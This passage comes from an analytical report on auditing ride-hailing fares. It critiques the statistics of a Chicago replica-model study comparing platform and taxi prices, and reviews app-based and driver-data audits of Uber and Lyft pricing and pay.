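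A replica doesn't reveal the platform's pricing rule, because different rules can produce the same fares. Suppose one formula charges $2.50 a mile and another charges $1.00 a mile plus 50 cents a minute. If every trip in the training data moved at 20 miles an hour, each mile took 3 minutes and the two formulas would give the same fares. For a 2-mile taxi trip that took 12 minutes in traffic, the first gives $5 and the second $8.

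Real trips vary in speed, so a regression could rule out one of these formulas, but different formulas can still fit the same fares equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a research review, notes that equally good models often disagree about which inputs matter. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the same warning about replica models, which are usually called surrogates. If the Chicago replica gave higher fares for a neighborhood, the platform's formula might use location, or the replica might be using location as a proxy for surge.

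A replica tells auditors even less about the platform's aims and reasons. The platform might charge a high fare at 5 p.m. to attract drivers or to profit from commuters with no alternative, and the replica's coefficients would be the same in either case.

### What other audits with surrogates have found

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, were early to audit secret algorithms in this way. Like Liu and colleagues, they assumed the auditor has a file of past results but can't submit new cases. They trained one model to imitate an algorithm's risk scores and a second to predict what happened to the people it scored, then looked for differences between the two models.

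The method worked well when the file contained all the inputs. Tan and colleagues scored police stops with a known formula that gave 3 points for one factor and 1 point for each of two others. Their model recovered those numbers. They also imitated a Chicago Police Department score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The file had 16 characteristics, and the police said they used 8 of them. The imitation gave weight to those 8 and none to the others, which included race and sex.

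Imitation worked much less well for COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a scale of 1 to 10, the imitation was typically off by 2 points, whether Tan and colleagues used a linear model or a more flexible one. More data barely helped. Training on 1,000 people gave an error of 2.1, and adding 3,000 people to the full dataset lowered it from 2.0 to 1.98. They concluded that missing inputs were a bigger problem than sample size.

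They also devised a test for missing inputs. If the algorithm relied on useful information that the auditor lacks, the auditor's two models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The COMPAS data showed this pattern. Auditors can't use the test on fares because a fare isn't a forecast that can be compared with a later outcome.

Auditors do better when they can submit their own cases. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 8 models on stroke patients' records and made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw each. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 using only the predictions each model returned. The surrogate models it wrote had an average R² of 0.976, and it found the planted flaw in 96 percent of its attempts. For two of the models, access to their internal workings raised the surrogates' R² only from 0.947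 to 0.951.

These results show how much an auditor can learn from outputs alone when it has every input and can request unlimited predictions, conditions that Chicago's records don't offer. Even under these conditions, 15 percent of the checkable problems the auditor reported were not in the model, and many others were real but too small to meet Liu and Yang's threshold.

High agreement on outputs also doesn't show that a surrogate works the same way as the original. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that matching predictions did not ensure that the models relied on the same inputs. It recommends testing a surrogate for the kind of conclusion the researcher wants to draw. For Chicago, that means testing whether the replica gives the right average fare for taxi trips.

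Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguish audits that check an algorithm's outputs directly against a stated rule from audits that study a surrogate. Writing mainly about French law, they expect the second kind to carry less weight in court, because any statement based on a surrogate is an assumption about the real algorithm.

### Checks on the Chicago replica

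The simplest check, which needs no new data, is to sort the ride-hailing trips set aside for testing by hour, area and length, and report the average error in each group as well as the RMSE. An average error near zero in every group would be reassuring. If the errors differ, the researcher can weight them by each group's share of taxi trips, as in the calculation that gave −$1.50. This corrects for recorded differences between taxi and ride-hailing trips, such as length, but not for unrecorded ones, such as people hailing taxis to avoid a surge.

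A second check is to train a more flexible model on the same inputs. If its error is much lower than $5.35, the linear formula caused much of the error. If it does no better, and more training trips don't help either, missing inputs are the likelier cause, as they were for COMPAS. The researcher could also train on January to September and test on October to December, to see whether a change in the platforms' pricing during the year makes the replica unreliable.

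These checks all use fares that ride-hailing passengers paid, so they can't measure how much missing inputs bias the replica's prices for taxi trips. To measure that, the researcher needs platform prices for trips that people are taking by taxi. As each cab leaves a taxi stand, volunteers could request a quote in the apps for its destination.

A modest number of quotes could correct a very large number of predictions. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

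corrected average = average prediction + average of (quote − prediction) on the quoted trips

Suppose taxi fares average $14.50 and the replica's predictions for the same trips average $14.00, so the platforms look 50 cents cheaper. The researcher then collects real quotes for 400 of the trips, chosen at random, and finds that they average $1.20 more than the replica's predictions for those trips. The corrected average is $15.20, which makes the platforms 70 cents more expensive than taxis.

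If the errors have the same spread as in the 2024 study, the 95 percent interval extends 52 cents either side, from $14.68 to $15.72. With the 400 quotes alone, it would extend 96 cents either side, and matching the narrower interval would take about 1,300 quotes. A biased replica can therefore still be useful if someone measures its bias.

The correction works only if the quoted trips are a random sample of the taxi trips and the researcher trained the replica on other data. In a test on housing prices, Song and colleagues found that using the same data to train the model and to correct it made the intervals too narrow. They also found that no version of the method removes the bias when larger or smaller results are more likely to be missing. This could happen if volunteers fail to get a quote when cars are scarce, which is when fares are likely to be highest.

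The researcher would need to subtract taxes and fees from each quote and retrain the replica on current trips, since 2026 quotes can't correct a model of 2023 fares. The quotes would also show the company and type of car, so the researcher could see how much of the replica's error comes from leaving those out.

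## Testing whether platform fares exceed taxi fares

News reports that fares had "skyrocketed" led Liu and colleagues to expect that platforms overcharged passengers. They used the replica model to predict a platform fare for each of the 5,808,081 taxi trips in their data, then compared the predictions with the taxi fares, leaving out taxes and fees.

| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| All predicted fares with all taxi fares (Mann–Whitney test) | The distributions differ, with a p-value of 0.000 |
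| Each trip's 95 percent interval with its taxi fare | 14.83% of intervals lie below the taxi fare and 0.89% above it |
| Average predicted fare with average taxi fare (t-test) | Null hypothesis not rejected |

They concluded that there was too little evidence to say platforms charged more than taxis. In their discussion, they also wrote that platforms saved riders money on about 15 percent of rides and overcharged on less than 1 percent, and that riders hold "a biased impression" that the service is overpriced. The results don't support these stronger statements, and even the cautious conclusion depends on which null hypothesis they tested.

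### The test of the average difference

The t-test works as follows:

1. For each taxi trip, subtract the taxi fare from the predicted platform fare: D = f̂(X) − g(X).
2. Average the differences over all the trips.
3. Calculate the standard error of this average, which is its typical chance error, and enlarge it to allow for the replica's mistakes.
4. Divide the average by the standard error to get the t-statistic.
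5. Convert the t-statistic to a one-tailed p-value, which counts only differences in one direction, and reject the null hypothesis if it is below 0.05.

The enlargement in the third step can change the result. Liu and colleagues do not print their formula, but if the replica's errors are independent from trip to trip, the natural one is

standard error = √((s² + 5.35²) / n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, 5.35 is the replica's typical error in dollars and n is the number of trips. Suppose 100 trips have an average difference of $1.20 and s is $6. A researcher who treated the predictions as real fares would get a standard error of 60 cents, a t-statistic of 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.02. With the replica's error included, the standard error is 80 cents, the t-statistic is 1.5 and the p-value is about 0.07, so the difference is no longer significant. Salerno and colleagues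 warn that researchers who use predictions as if they were observations often understate their uncertainty in this way. The Chicago study avoided that mistake.

With millions of trips, the enlargement makes almost no difference. The replica's error contributes only

5.35 / √5,808,081 = 5.35 / 2,410 ≈ $0.002

to the standard error. If s is again $6, the full standard error is about a third of a cent, and the test would find an average difference of just over half a cent significant.

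### Two opposite null hypotheses

Liu and colleagues contradict themselves when stating their null hypothesis. They write it in symbols as an average difference of at least zero, but describe it in words as a difference less than or equal to zero.

| | Version in symbols | Version in words |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Platforms cost at least as much as taxis | Platforms cost no more than taxis |
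| Rejecting it would show | Platforms are cheaper on average | Platforms are more expensive on average |
| Failing to reject it means | Nobody has shown that platforms are cheaper | Nobody has shown that platforms are more expensive |

Their conclusion matches the version in words. If they instead tested the version in symbols, they failed to show that platforms were cheaper, and platforms could have been overcharging by any amount.

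The study gives no average difference, t-statistic or exact p-value for this test. Readers could have told from the t-statistic alone which null hypothesis the researchers had failed to reject. A value of −3, for example, would have a p-value of about 0.001 under the version in symbols and 0.999 under the version in words.

If the intervals extend $10.49 either side of each prediction and the differences follow a bell curve, the 14.83 and 0.89 percent imply an average difference of about −$4.07, with a standard deviation of $6.15. With a standard error of a third of a cent, the researchers would then have overwhelmingly rejected the version in symbols. Since they rejected nothing, they probably tested the version in words.

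They may also have used a much larger standard error. If they added the replica's error variance without dividing it by the number of trips, the standard error would be about $5.35. The average difference would then have to exceed $8.80 to be significant in a one-sided test, so an average of −$4.07 would not be enough to reject either version of the null hypothesis.

### Why "less than 1 percent" does not follow

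The claim about overcharging comes from comparing each taxi fare with an interval around the predicted platform fare. As the previous section explained, these intervals must be close to prediction intervals for single trips, which extend about $10.50 on either side of the predicted fare. If the replica predicts $14 for a trip that cost $8 by taxi, the interval runs from about $3.50 to $24.50. It includes $8, so the trip doesn't count as overcharged, even though the predicted fare is 75 percent higher than the taxi fare.

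A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For this method, power is how often the interval would lie above the taxi fare if a platform overcharged every passenger by the same amount. The table was calculated on the assumption that the replica's errors follow a bell curve and average zero.

| Overcharge on every trip | Trips the intervals would identify as overcharged |
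|---|---|
| $0 | 2.5% |
| $3 | 8% |
| $6 | 20% |
| $10.49 | 50% |
| $15 | 80% |

If a platform overcharged every passenger by $3, the method would identify only 8 percent of the trips. If it charged exactly the taxi fare on every trip, the method would still identify 2.5 percent by mistake. The reported 0.89 percent is below that false alarm rate. This is some evidence against a large overcharge on most trips, but it isn't an estimate of how many passengers paid too much.

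The method is also much less sensitive for short trips. An $8 taxi trip counts as overcharged only if the predicted platform fare exceeds $18.49, more than twice the taxi fare. No taxi trip under $10.49 can count as cheaper by platform, because the predicted fare would have to be negative, but a $40 trip counts as cheaper if the predicted fare is 27 percent lower. The trips in the 14.83 percent must therefore all have taxi fares above $10.49, and long trips are probably overrepresented among them.

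For the other 84.28 percent of trips, or about 4.9 million, the taxi fare was inside the interval. These trips are undecided, and nothing in the counts shows that the two services would have cost the same. Suppose the platform was $12 cheaper on the 14.83 percent and $12 more expensive on the 0.89 percent:

| Difference on the undecided trips | Average difference over all trips |
|---|---|
| Platform $3 cheaper | −$4.20 |
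| No difference | −$1.67 |
| Platform $3 more expensive | +$0.86 |

In the last row, 85 percent of taxi passengers would have paid more on a platform, and the average passenger would have lost money by switching. The interval counts would be the same in all three cases, so the −$4.07 calculated above is only a rough guide, because it depends on the differences following a bell curve.

### What the Mann–Whitney test compares

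The Mann–Whitney test compares two lists of numbers by rank. Here it is equivalent to pairing every predicted fare with every taxi fare and counting how often the predicted fare is higher. If the two lists had the same distribution, the predicted fare would be higher half the time, apart from ties. The reported p-value of 0.000 is rounded, so the actual value is below 0.0005.

The predicted fares would probably have a different distribution even if platforms charged the same as taxis, because a replica's predictions vary less than real fares. Suppose both services charge $8 for three of every four trips and $24 for the fourth, and the replica lacks the information needed to tell which trips are expensive. It predicts the average, $12, for all of them. The average predicted fare equals the average taxi fare, yet a randomly chosen prediction exceeds a randomly chosen taxi fare 75 percent of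 the time. With enough trips, the difference would be highly significant in the test even though the two services charge identical prices.

Smaller differences in spread can have the same effect. In *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, Fagerland (2012) drew samples of 1,000 from pairs of skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations that differed by 10 percent. The Mann–Whitney test gave a significant result in 99 percent of trials with one type of distribution and in 28 percent with another. A t-test did so in about 5 percent of trials, as it should when the means are equal. In the Chicago replica's test on ride-hailing trips, the standard deviation of the actual fares was about 20 percent larger than that of the predictions.

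The size of the taxi file makes the test even more sensitive. With 5.8 million fares in each list, all treated as independent, the test would give a significant result if predicted fares were higher in 50.04 percent of pairs instead of 50 percent. Fagerland recommends t-tests with confidence intervals for large studies that aim to compare averages.

The Mann–Whitney test also ignores which taxi trip each prediction belongs to, so it compares the predicted fare for a ride to the airport with the taxi fare for a ride across downtown. Suppose 100 trips cost between $5 and $80 by taxi, and a platform charges exactly $1 more for each. The test would probably miss this consistent difference because $1 is small compared with the spread of fares. The t-test avoids this problem by subtracting one fare from the other trip by trip.

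### More trips cannot remove a shared bias

The tiny standard error of the average assumes that the replica's errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ instead, the replica's contribution to the standard error is

5.35 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.01, the standard error is about 54 cents, more than 200 times the figure for independent errors. Adding trips reduces only the second term under the square root, which is already close to zero, so the standard error would still be about 54 cents in a city with a billion taxi trips.

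Surge pricing that the replica doesn't capture could produce such a correlation. The enlarged variance in the 2024 study allows for scatter around the right average, but not for a wrong average. Liu and colleagues suggest that firmer conclusions may require more data, but more trips of the same kind would not correct a wrong average.

A large dataset can give badly wrong estimates. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of Covid vaccination with official records. One recruited its respondents through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, though its margin of error was too small to see on a chart. A survey of about 1,000 people from a carefully recruited panel was off by 4.2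 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

A similar calculation works for fares. Suppose the replica's prices for taxi trips are $1 too low on average. The average of about 95 randomly sampled real platform prices would also typically be off by $1, if those prices vary as much as the ride-hailing fares the replica was tested on (a standard deviation of $9.77). The replica's average over 5.8 million trips would therefore be no more accurate than the average of those 95 real prices.

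### Reporting the difference with an allowance for bias

The most useful addition to the study would be the average fare difference in dollars, with an interval showing its uncertainty. Separate averages for short and long trips would show whether lower platform fares on long trips offset higher ones on short trips in the overall average.

The interval should allow for bias as well as chance. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) gives a simple way to do this, which is to set a limit b on how large the bias could be and add it to the usual margin:

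half-length of the interval = b + 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the average difference is −$2.00 and the standard error is a third of a cent. If the researcher is confident that the bias is at most $1, the interval runs from −$3.01 to −$0.99, and platforms are cheaper on average. If the bias could be as large as $2.50, the interval runs from −$4.51 to $0.51, and the researcher can't tell which service is cheaper.

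In this example, nearly all of the interval's width comes from b. The same was true in *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data*, where b was 42 to 45 times the standard error and doubling the estimated noise would have widened the intervals by only 2.4 percent. A more exact formula can shorten the interval by about 10 percent when b and the standard error are similar in size, but it makes almost no difference when b is this much larger.

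Choosing b is difficult. A researcher can start with the replica's average errors on different kinds of ride-hailing trips, but these don't measure how much higher platform prices were when people chose taxis to avoid a surge. A researcher who can't defend any particular limit can instead report how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. With an average difference of −$2.00, the bias would have to be just under $2.00, and readers could judge whether that was plausible.

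### Testing whether the fares are close enough

Failing to find overcharging is not evidence that fares are equal. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this confusion one of the most widespread errors in scientific writing. They recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible.

The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-tailed tests. One has the null hypothesis that platforms are cheaper by at least Δ, and the other that they are more expensive by at least Δ. Their t-statistics are

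t₁ = (average difference + Δ) / standard error

t₂ = (average difference − Δ) / standard error

In a large sample, the researcher rejects both null hypotheses if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Combined with an ordinary test for a difference, which uses the 95 percent interval, this gives four possible outcomes, as Lakens (2017) sets out in *Equivalence Tests*. Here they are for invented fare comparisons with a margin of $1:

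| Average difference | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.30 | −$0.29 to $0.69 | −$0.39 to $0.79 | No difference detected, and any difference is under $1 |
| $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.24 to $0.56 | $0.20 to $0.60 | Platforms are more expensive, but by less than $1 |
| $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.34 to $2.66 | $1.22 to $2.78 | Platforms are more expensive by more than $1 |
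| $0.50 | $0.60 | −$0.49 to $1.49 | −$0.68 to $1.68 | Undecided |

With an ordinary significance test, the result would be "no significant difference" for both the top and bottom rows, so the equivalence test is needed to distinguish a small difference from an imprecise estimate.

An auditor concerned only with overcharging can drop the test for cheaper fares and use t₂ alone. Rejecting its null hypothesis would show that platform fares exceed taxi fares by less than Δ on average, if at all. This would be evidence in the platforms' favor, unlike the 2024 study's failure to reject its null hypothesis.

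The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that the interval runs from 80 cents to $1.40 could declare the fares equivalent by choosing $1.50, or avoid that conclusion by choosing $1. Tomek and colleagues write that no universal rule exists and that the choice depends on the context and on what people will do with the result. In drug testing, for example, two versions of a medicine count as equivalent if the interval for their ratio falls between 0.80 and 1.25. By that standard, a platform could charge almost $25 for a $20 taxi ride, which few passengers would consider the same price. Even a $1 difference may not be negligible, since it would add up to $81 million across the 81 million ride-hailing trips in the Chicago study.

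Bias in the replica limits how small the equivalence margin can be. If the replica could be wrong by $1 on average, the interval extends at least $1 on either side of the estimate and can't fit inside a $1 margin. With a margin of $1.50, the fares would pass as equivalent only if the estimated difference was less than about 50 cents in either direction.

### Measuring the bias with real quotes

Prediction-powered inference, which the previous section used to correct the average platform fare, replaces a guess about the bias with a measurement. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For the difference between platforms and taxis, the formula is

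corrected difference = average of [f̂(X) − g(X)] over all N taxi trips + average of [f(X) − f̂(X)] over n quoted trips

Here f(X) is a real platform quote for a trip that someone took by taxi, so the second average is the correction for bias. The standard error is

√(σ_D² / N + σ_e² / n)

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the predicted differences and σ_e is the standard deviation of the replica's errors. When N is in the millions, the first term is negligible, and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of quotes.

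If the errors on taxi trips have the same $5.35 spread as on ride-hailing trips, an auditor would need roughly the following numbers of quotes for an 80 percent chance of success:

| Size of overcharge, or margin | Quotes to detect that average overcharge | Quotes to show equivalence within that margin, if fares are truly equal on average |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 45 | 60 |
| $1.00 | 180 | 245 |
| $0.50 | 710 | 980 |
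| $0.25 | 2,830 | 3,920 |

About 180 well-chosen quotes could therefore answer a question that 87 million recorded trips left open.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems where they knew the right answer, such as the share of galaxies with spiral arms and the loss of forest in the Amazon. Intervals based on predictions alone missed the answer each time, while the corrected intervals included it. In six applications, the researchers needed 15 to 60 percent fewer true values than they would have without predictions. For the forest question, they needed 21 checked plots instead of 35.

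The saving on fares might be smaller. Each quoted trip also has a taxi fare, so the auditor could average the quote minus the taxi fare without using a replica. If those differences have a standard deviation of $6, 400 quotes give a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 59 cents, compared with 52 cents using the replica. A poor replica could make the interval wider than the quotes alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing a weight, λ, from the data. The method uses the predictions in full at λ = 1 and ignores them at λ = 0.

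### Why recorded ride-hailing fares cannot replace the quotes

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that prediction-powered inference needs some true values from the population the researcher wants to study. Here that population is taxi trips, so Chicago's published platform fares aren't enough on their own to make the correction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues do offer a way to use true values from a different population, with the same kind of weighting that the previous section applied to the replica's errors. Each ride-hailing trip gets the weight

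w(X) = how common trips like X are among taxi trips / how common they are among ride-hailing trips

The method requires that, among trips with the same recorded details, the prices a platform would charge have the same distribution for trips people took by taxi as for trips they took by platform.

Surge pricing probably breaks this condition. Suppose the city's file lists two periods under the same time, and 100 people want to make the same trip in each period. In the first, the platform charges $16, and 90 people use it while 10 take taxis. In the second, it charges $32, and 50 people use it while 50 take taxis.

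| | Took the platform | Took a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Platform price $16 | 90 | 10 |
| Platform price $32 | 50 | 50 |
| Average platform price | $21.71 | $29.33 |

The city's file contains only the fares of people who took the platform, so a replica would predict $21.71. The people who took taxis would have paid $29.33 on average on the platform. Weighting can't correct this $7.62 gap because all 200 trips have the same recorded details.

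For 2023, the closest substitute is the price quoted on canceled requests, which the city can ask platforms to supply. Some passengers who canceled presumably took taxis, but the request file would not show which ones.

If volunteers in a new study collected quotes only at downtown taxi stands, the sample would include too few trips from other neighborhoods. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to samples that differ from the target population in recorded characteristics, so the auditor could adjust for distance and time of day. This adjustment would not make up for areas with no quotes.

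A correction that works for a whole city may not work for each neighborhood. When Salerno and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to their Florida turnout estimates, using the true race of 20 percent of voters, the error for white voters fell from 0.96 to 0.02 percentage points, but the error for Black voters rose from 0.10 to 0.18. An auditor checking for overcharges in particular neighborhoods would need enough quotes from each one. Detecting a $1 overcharge in each of Chicago's 77 community areas would take nearly 14,000 quotes, instead of 180 for the city as a whole.

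## Audits that collect prices and pay from apps and drivers

Chicago's public file has no price quotes, surge pricing records or driver pay, so auditors who need this data have to get it from the apps or the people who use them.

### Forty-three copies of the Uber app

*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015) is an influential early audit from when Uber still applied a visible surge multiplier to its standard rates. The researchers wrote a script that imitated the passenger app and ran 43 copies, each with its own account and a location they chose. Every five seconds, each copy received from Uber's server the positions of the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. The copies collected data in midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April 2015 and in downtown San Francisco for the next two.

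The researchers first tested whether their method was sound. When they put all 43 copies of the app in one place, every copy showed the same cars, waits and multipliers. In quiet neighborhoods at 4 a.m., the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour, so 43 open apps did not cause a surge. They also replayed a week of New York taxi trips from 2013 in a simulator that answered requests as Uber's server did. The method detected 97 percent of the cabs and 95 percent of the times a cab disappeared from the map because it had picked someone up.

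Uber divided each city into areas, probably drawn by hand, and gave each a separate surge multiplier, which it updated every five minutes. There was no surge 86 percent of the time in midtown Manhattan, but only 43 percent of the time in downtown San Francisco, where the multiplier once reached 4.1. About 40 percent of surges lasted a single five-minute interval.

Near Times Square, a passenger facing a surge could have found a lower multiplier within walking distance 10 to 20 percent of the time. In more than half of those cases, the multiplier was lower by at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues call this a saving of 50 percent or more, but that is a percentage of the standard fare. A passenger who walks from an area at 2.0 to one at 1.5 saves 25 percent of the surge fare.

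In April 2015, the copies began to show different multipliers in the same area at the same time. A copy would go back to the multiplier from the previous five minutes for 20 to 30 seconds while others showed the current one. About 90 percent of these episodes affected only one copy. The researchers reported them to Uber, whose engineers traced them to a bug that sent out-of-date multipliers to random customers.

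Suppose the multiplier rises from 1.0 to 1.5 at 5:10 p.m. At 5:12, a phone affected by the bug shows $20 for a trip that costs $30 on the phone beside it. An auditor with one quote from each phone could easily mistake this for personal pricing. Chen and colleagues had a continuous record from every copy of the app, so they could see that the odd values were old ones appearing at random.

They had less success predicting surges. Their regressions used the current multiplier, the estimated wait and the gap between available cars and bookings to predict the multiplier five minutes later. R² ranged from 0.37 to 0.57, which suggests that Uber used information the app did not reveal or that surges were very erratic.

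The method recorded surge multipliers but not fares or driver pay. A car could also disappear from the map because its driver had logged off. The method could not count passengers who wanted a ride but could not get one. The audit did not cover Lyft, which showed its surge price only after a passenger requested a car. Upfront pricing has since removed the separate multiplier from many passengers' screens, so an auditor now has to compare complete fares.

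### Different prices for the same ride

Consumer Reports made that comparison in March and April 2026. Its 174 volunteers looked up fares on 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, and took screenshots. Volunteers checking the same route generally did so within six minutes of each other, often within the same minute. In 12 in-person tests in Portland, Oregon, volunteers also bought rides.

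Every route had at least two groups of prices that differed by 5 percent or more. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4 percent. On an 18-mile Lyft route in Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices. About half would have paid roughly $40, but seven saw prices under $31 and at least one saw about $65.

Consumer Reports originally published a median of 49.8 percent. Uber then matched the anonymized quotes to its own records and found that three volunteers had made mistakes. One had looked at Uber Reserve, a more expensive service for booking ahead, and two had entered a wrong address. Consumer Reports removed seven quotes, which lowered the median to 42.4 percent.

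A measure based on the highest and lowest prices is sensitive to a few quotes and tends to grow with the number of volunteers. If quotes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the average fare, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 15 percent of the average with 10 volunteers and 22 percent with 50. Uber objected to the measure for this reason and pointed out that, in the data it had received, over 80 percent of original fares were within 5 percent of the median.

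Both figures can be right. Uber's describes typical fares before discounts, while the 42.4 percent describes the extremes and apparently uses prices after discounts. Two routes show how much this matters:

| Quotes within a single minute | Before discounts | After discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix, 18 volunteers | about $55 to $60 | $41.21 to $56.96 |
| Lyft, Atlanta, 37 volunteers | $12.92 to $14.99 | $2.28 to $14.99 |

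In Phoenix, the gap was about 9 percent before discounts and 38 percent after them. Nearly half of the prices in the investigation came with an advertised saving, so promotions probably account for much of the spread.

Consumer Reports judged 12.4 percent of the advertised discounts to be fake. One volunteer in Florida saw a fare of $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, while 40 others on the route saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Uber replied that a crossed-out price next to the words "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares, not a discount. That would explain why the volunteer's final price matched everyone else's. But a passenger could reasonably take the crossed-out price as a sign of a special deal, and experts told Consumer Reports that few people would notice the distinction.

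### Personal pricing or noise?

Both companies say they do not use personal data to set the fare before discounts. In its reply, Uber also denies using customer segments. But both acknowledge using personal data to decide who gets a promotion, and neither has published a full list of the data it uses. So by their own account, the final price can depend on who the passenger is. It is still unclear whether the fare before discounts does too.

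Consumer Reports questions whether market conditions alone can explain the price differences, and there are several other possible explanations. Uber says that its prices can change within seconds, that errors in phones' GPS positions affect the estimated route, and that the app holds a quote for a while as the passenger decides. Two volunteers who took screenshots in the same minute could therefore have captured prices that Uber had calculated at different times.

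In Atlanta, the original fares fell into two main groups, at $12.92 to $12.94 and at $14.99. This pattern could come from a price change partway through the test, a random pricing experiment, or a rule that charges some customers more. The experts who reviewed the results thought such clusters were evidence of a common starting price, but Uber denies that one exists. In New York, 17 of 29 volunteers saw fares within two cents of each other, so at least that route clearly had a usual price at the time.

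Lyft raised the possibility of an "observer effect," in which dozens of people checking one route could have looked like a jump in demand. Wilson, who co-wrote the 2015 audit, thought this implausible for a few dozen people outside a very busy area. The 43 copies of the Uber app used in that audit had not caused a surge, but they were only left open and never requested a fare to a destination. If the volunteers did push up prices, later quotes on a route should be higher than earlier ones.

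Repeated quotes from the same people would be a better test of personal pricing. Suppose 160 volunteers each price five routes, and chance puts half of them in the expensive group on each route. About five volunteers (160 / 2⁵) would be in the expensive group all five times. If 20 were, something about the people or their phones would be affecting the price. The auditor could then have volunteers log in to their accounts on each other's phones. If the same accounts still got the high prices, a slow connection or a poor GPS signal would not explain it.

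Patents are weaker evidence. Lyft has patented a score for a customer's willingness to pay, and Uber's patents describe inferring things from how a person walks or holds the phone. Companies patent many ideas they never use, so the patents show that Lyft and Uber have considered such methods but don't establish that they use them to set fares.

### What a variable price does to the comparison with taxis

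The fare difference D(X) = f(X) − g(X) is a single number only if the platform has one price for each trip. If ten people request the same ride and see several prices, f(X) is a range, and the auditor has to decide what to compare with the taxi fare.

Suppose three of the ten see $17, five see $20 and two see $26. An auditor who reports only the average, $20.30, would show almost no difference from the $20.25 taxi fare in the earlier example, even though eight people would save money on the platform and two would pay $5.75 more.

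Variation between accounts also affects how many quotes an auditor needs. The previous section estimated that about 180 quotes could detect an average overcharge of $1, if their errors were independent. Suppose that some accounts regularly get better promotions, so that average prices differ between accounts with a standard deviation of $2, and that quotes on the same account vary by a further $5. The standard error of the average is then

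√(2² / number of accounts + 5² / number of quotes)

With 180 quotes from one account, this is $2.03, so the audit could not reliably detect a $1 overcharge. Spreading the quotes across 20 accounts lowers it to 58 cents, and across 180 accounts to 40 cents.

The auditor should record the fare before and after promotions. The original fare is better for studying how the platform prices a trip, while the discounted fare is what a passenger would pay. The auditor should be especially careful with new accounts, which may receive introductory offers that regular passengers don't get.

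### British drivers' own records

Binns and colleagues used drivers' legal requests for their own data to find out what drivers earn, which price quotes don't show. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that makes these requests for drivers. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and combine. The records cover 258 drivers and run from 2016 to 2024, with at least 100,000 trips in every year.

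The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, following an employment tribunal whose view Britain's Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The second follows Uber and counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. Neither figure deducts the driver's costs.

| Average hourly pay | All available time | Accepted trips only |
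|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | £15.98 | £29.46 |
| Year before upfront pricing, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £37.01 |
| Year after, adjusted for inflation | £19.06 | £35.91 |
| Change | −14% | −3% |

The share of available time that drivers spent on accepted trips, found by dividing one column by the other, fell from about 60 percent to 53 percent. Roughly four-fifths of the 14 percent drop in pay therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay for time on a job. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, which could lengthen waits under any pricing system.

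For 114 drivers with records throughout both years, average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Of these, 93 earned less and 21 earned more. The study does not specify whether this comparison is adjusted for inflation. If it is, some of the 93 may have earned the same or slightly more before the adjustment. The group also excludes anyone who stopped driving during the two years, perhaps because of low pay.

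Binns and colleagues found that drivers who gained and drivers who lost had similar hours and experience, but those who earned the same or more tended to accept a larger share of offers. In Kala's American data, however, drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more per trip. The two results are compatible, since a driver who accepts poorly paid trips may earn less per trip but spend less time waiting.

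### A stable average take rate that hid a change

After Uber replaced its fixed 25 percent commission in Britain with upfront pricing, its mean take rate was still 25 percent, as the company had said, but the median was 29 percent. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger's fare on others. Only 46 percent of drivers still received an average of at least 75 percent of the fare.

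A few very low take rates can pull the mean below the median. If Uber takes 35, 32, 29, 27 and 2 percent of the fare on five trips, the mean is 25 percent and the median is 29 percent.

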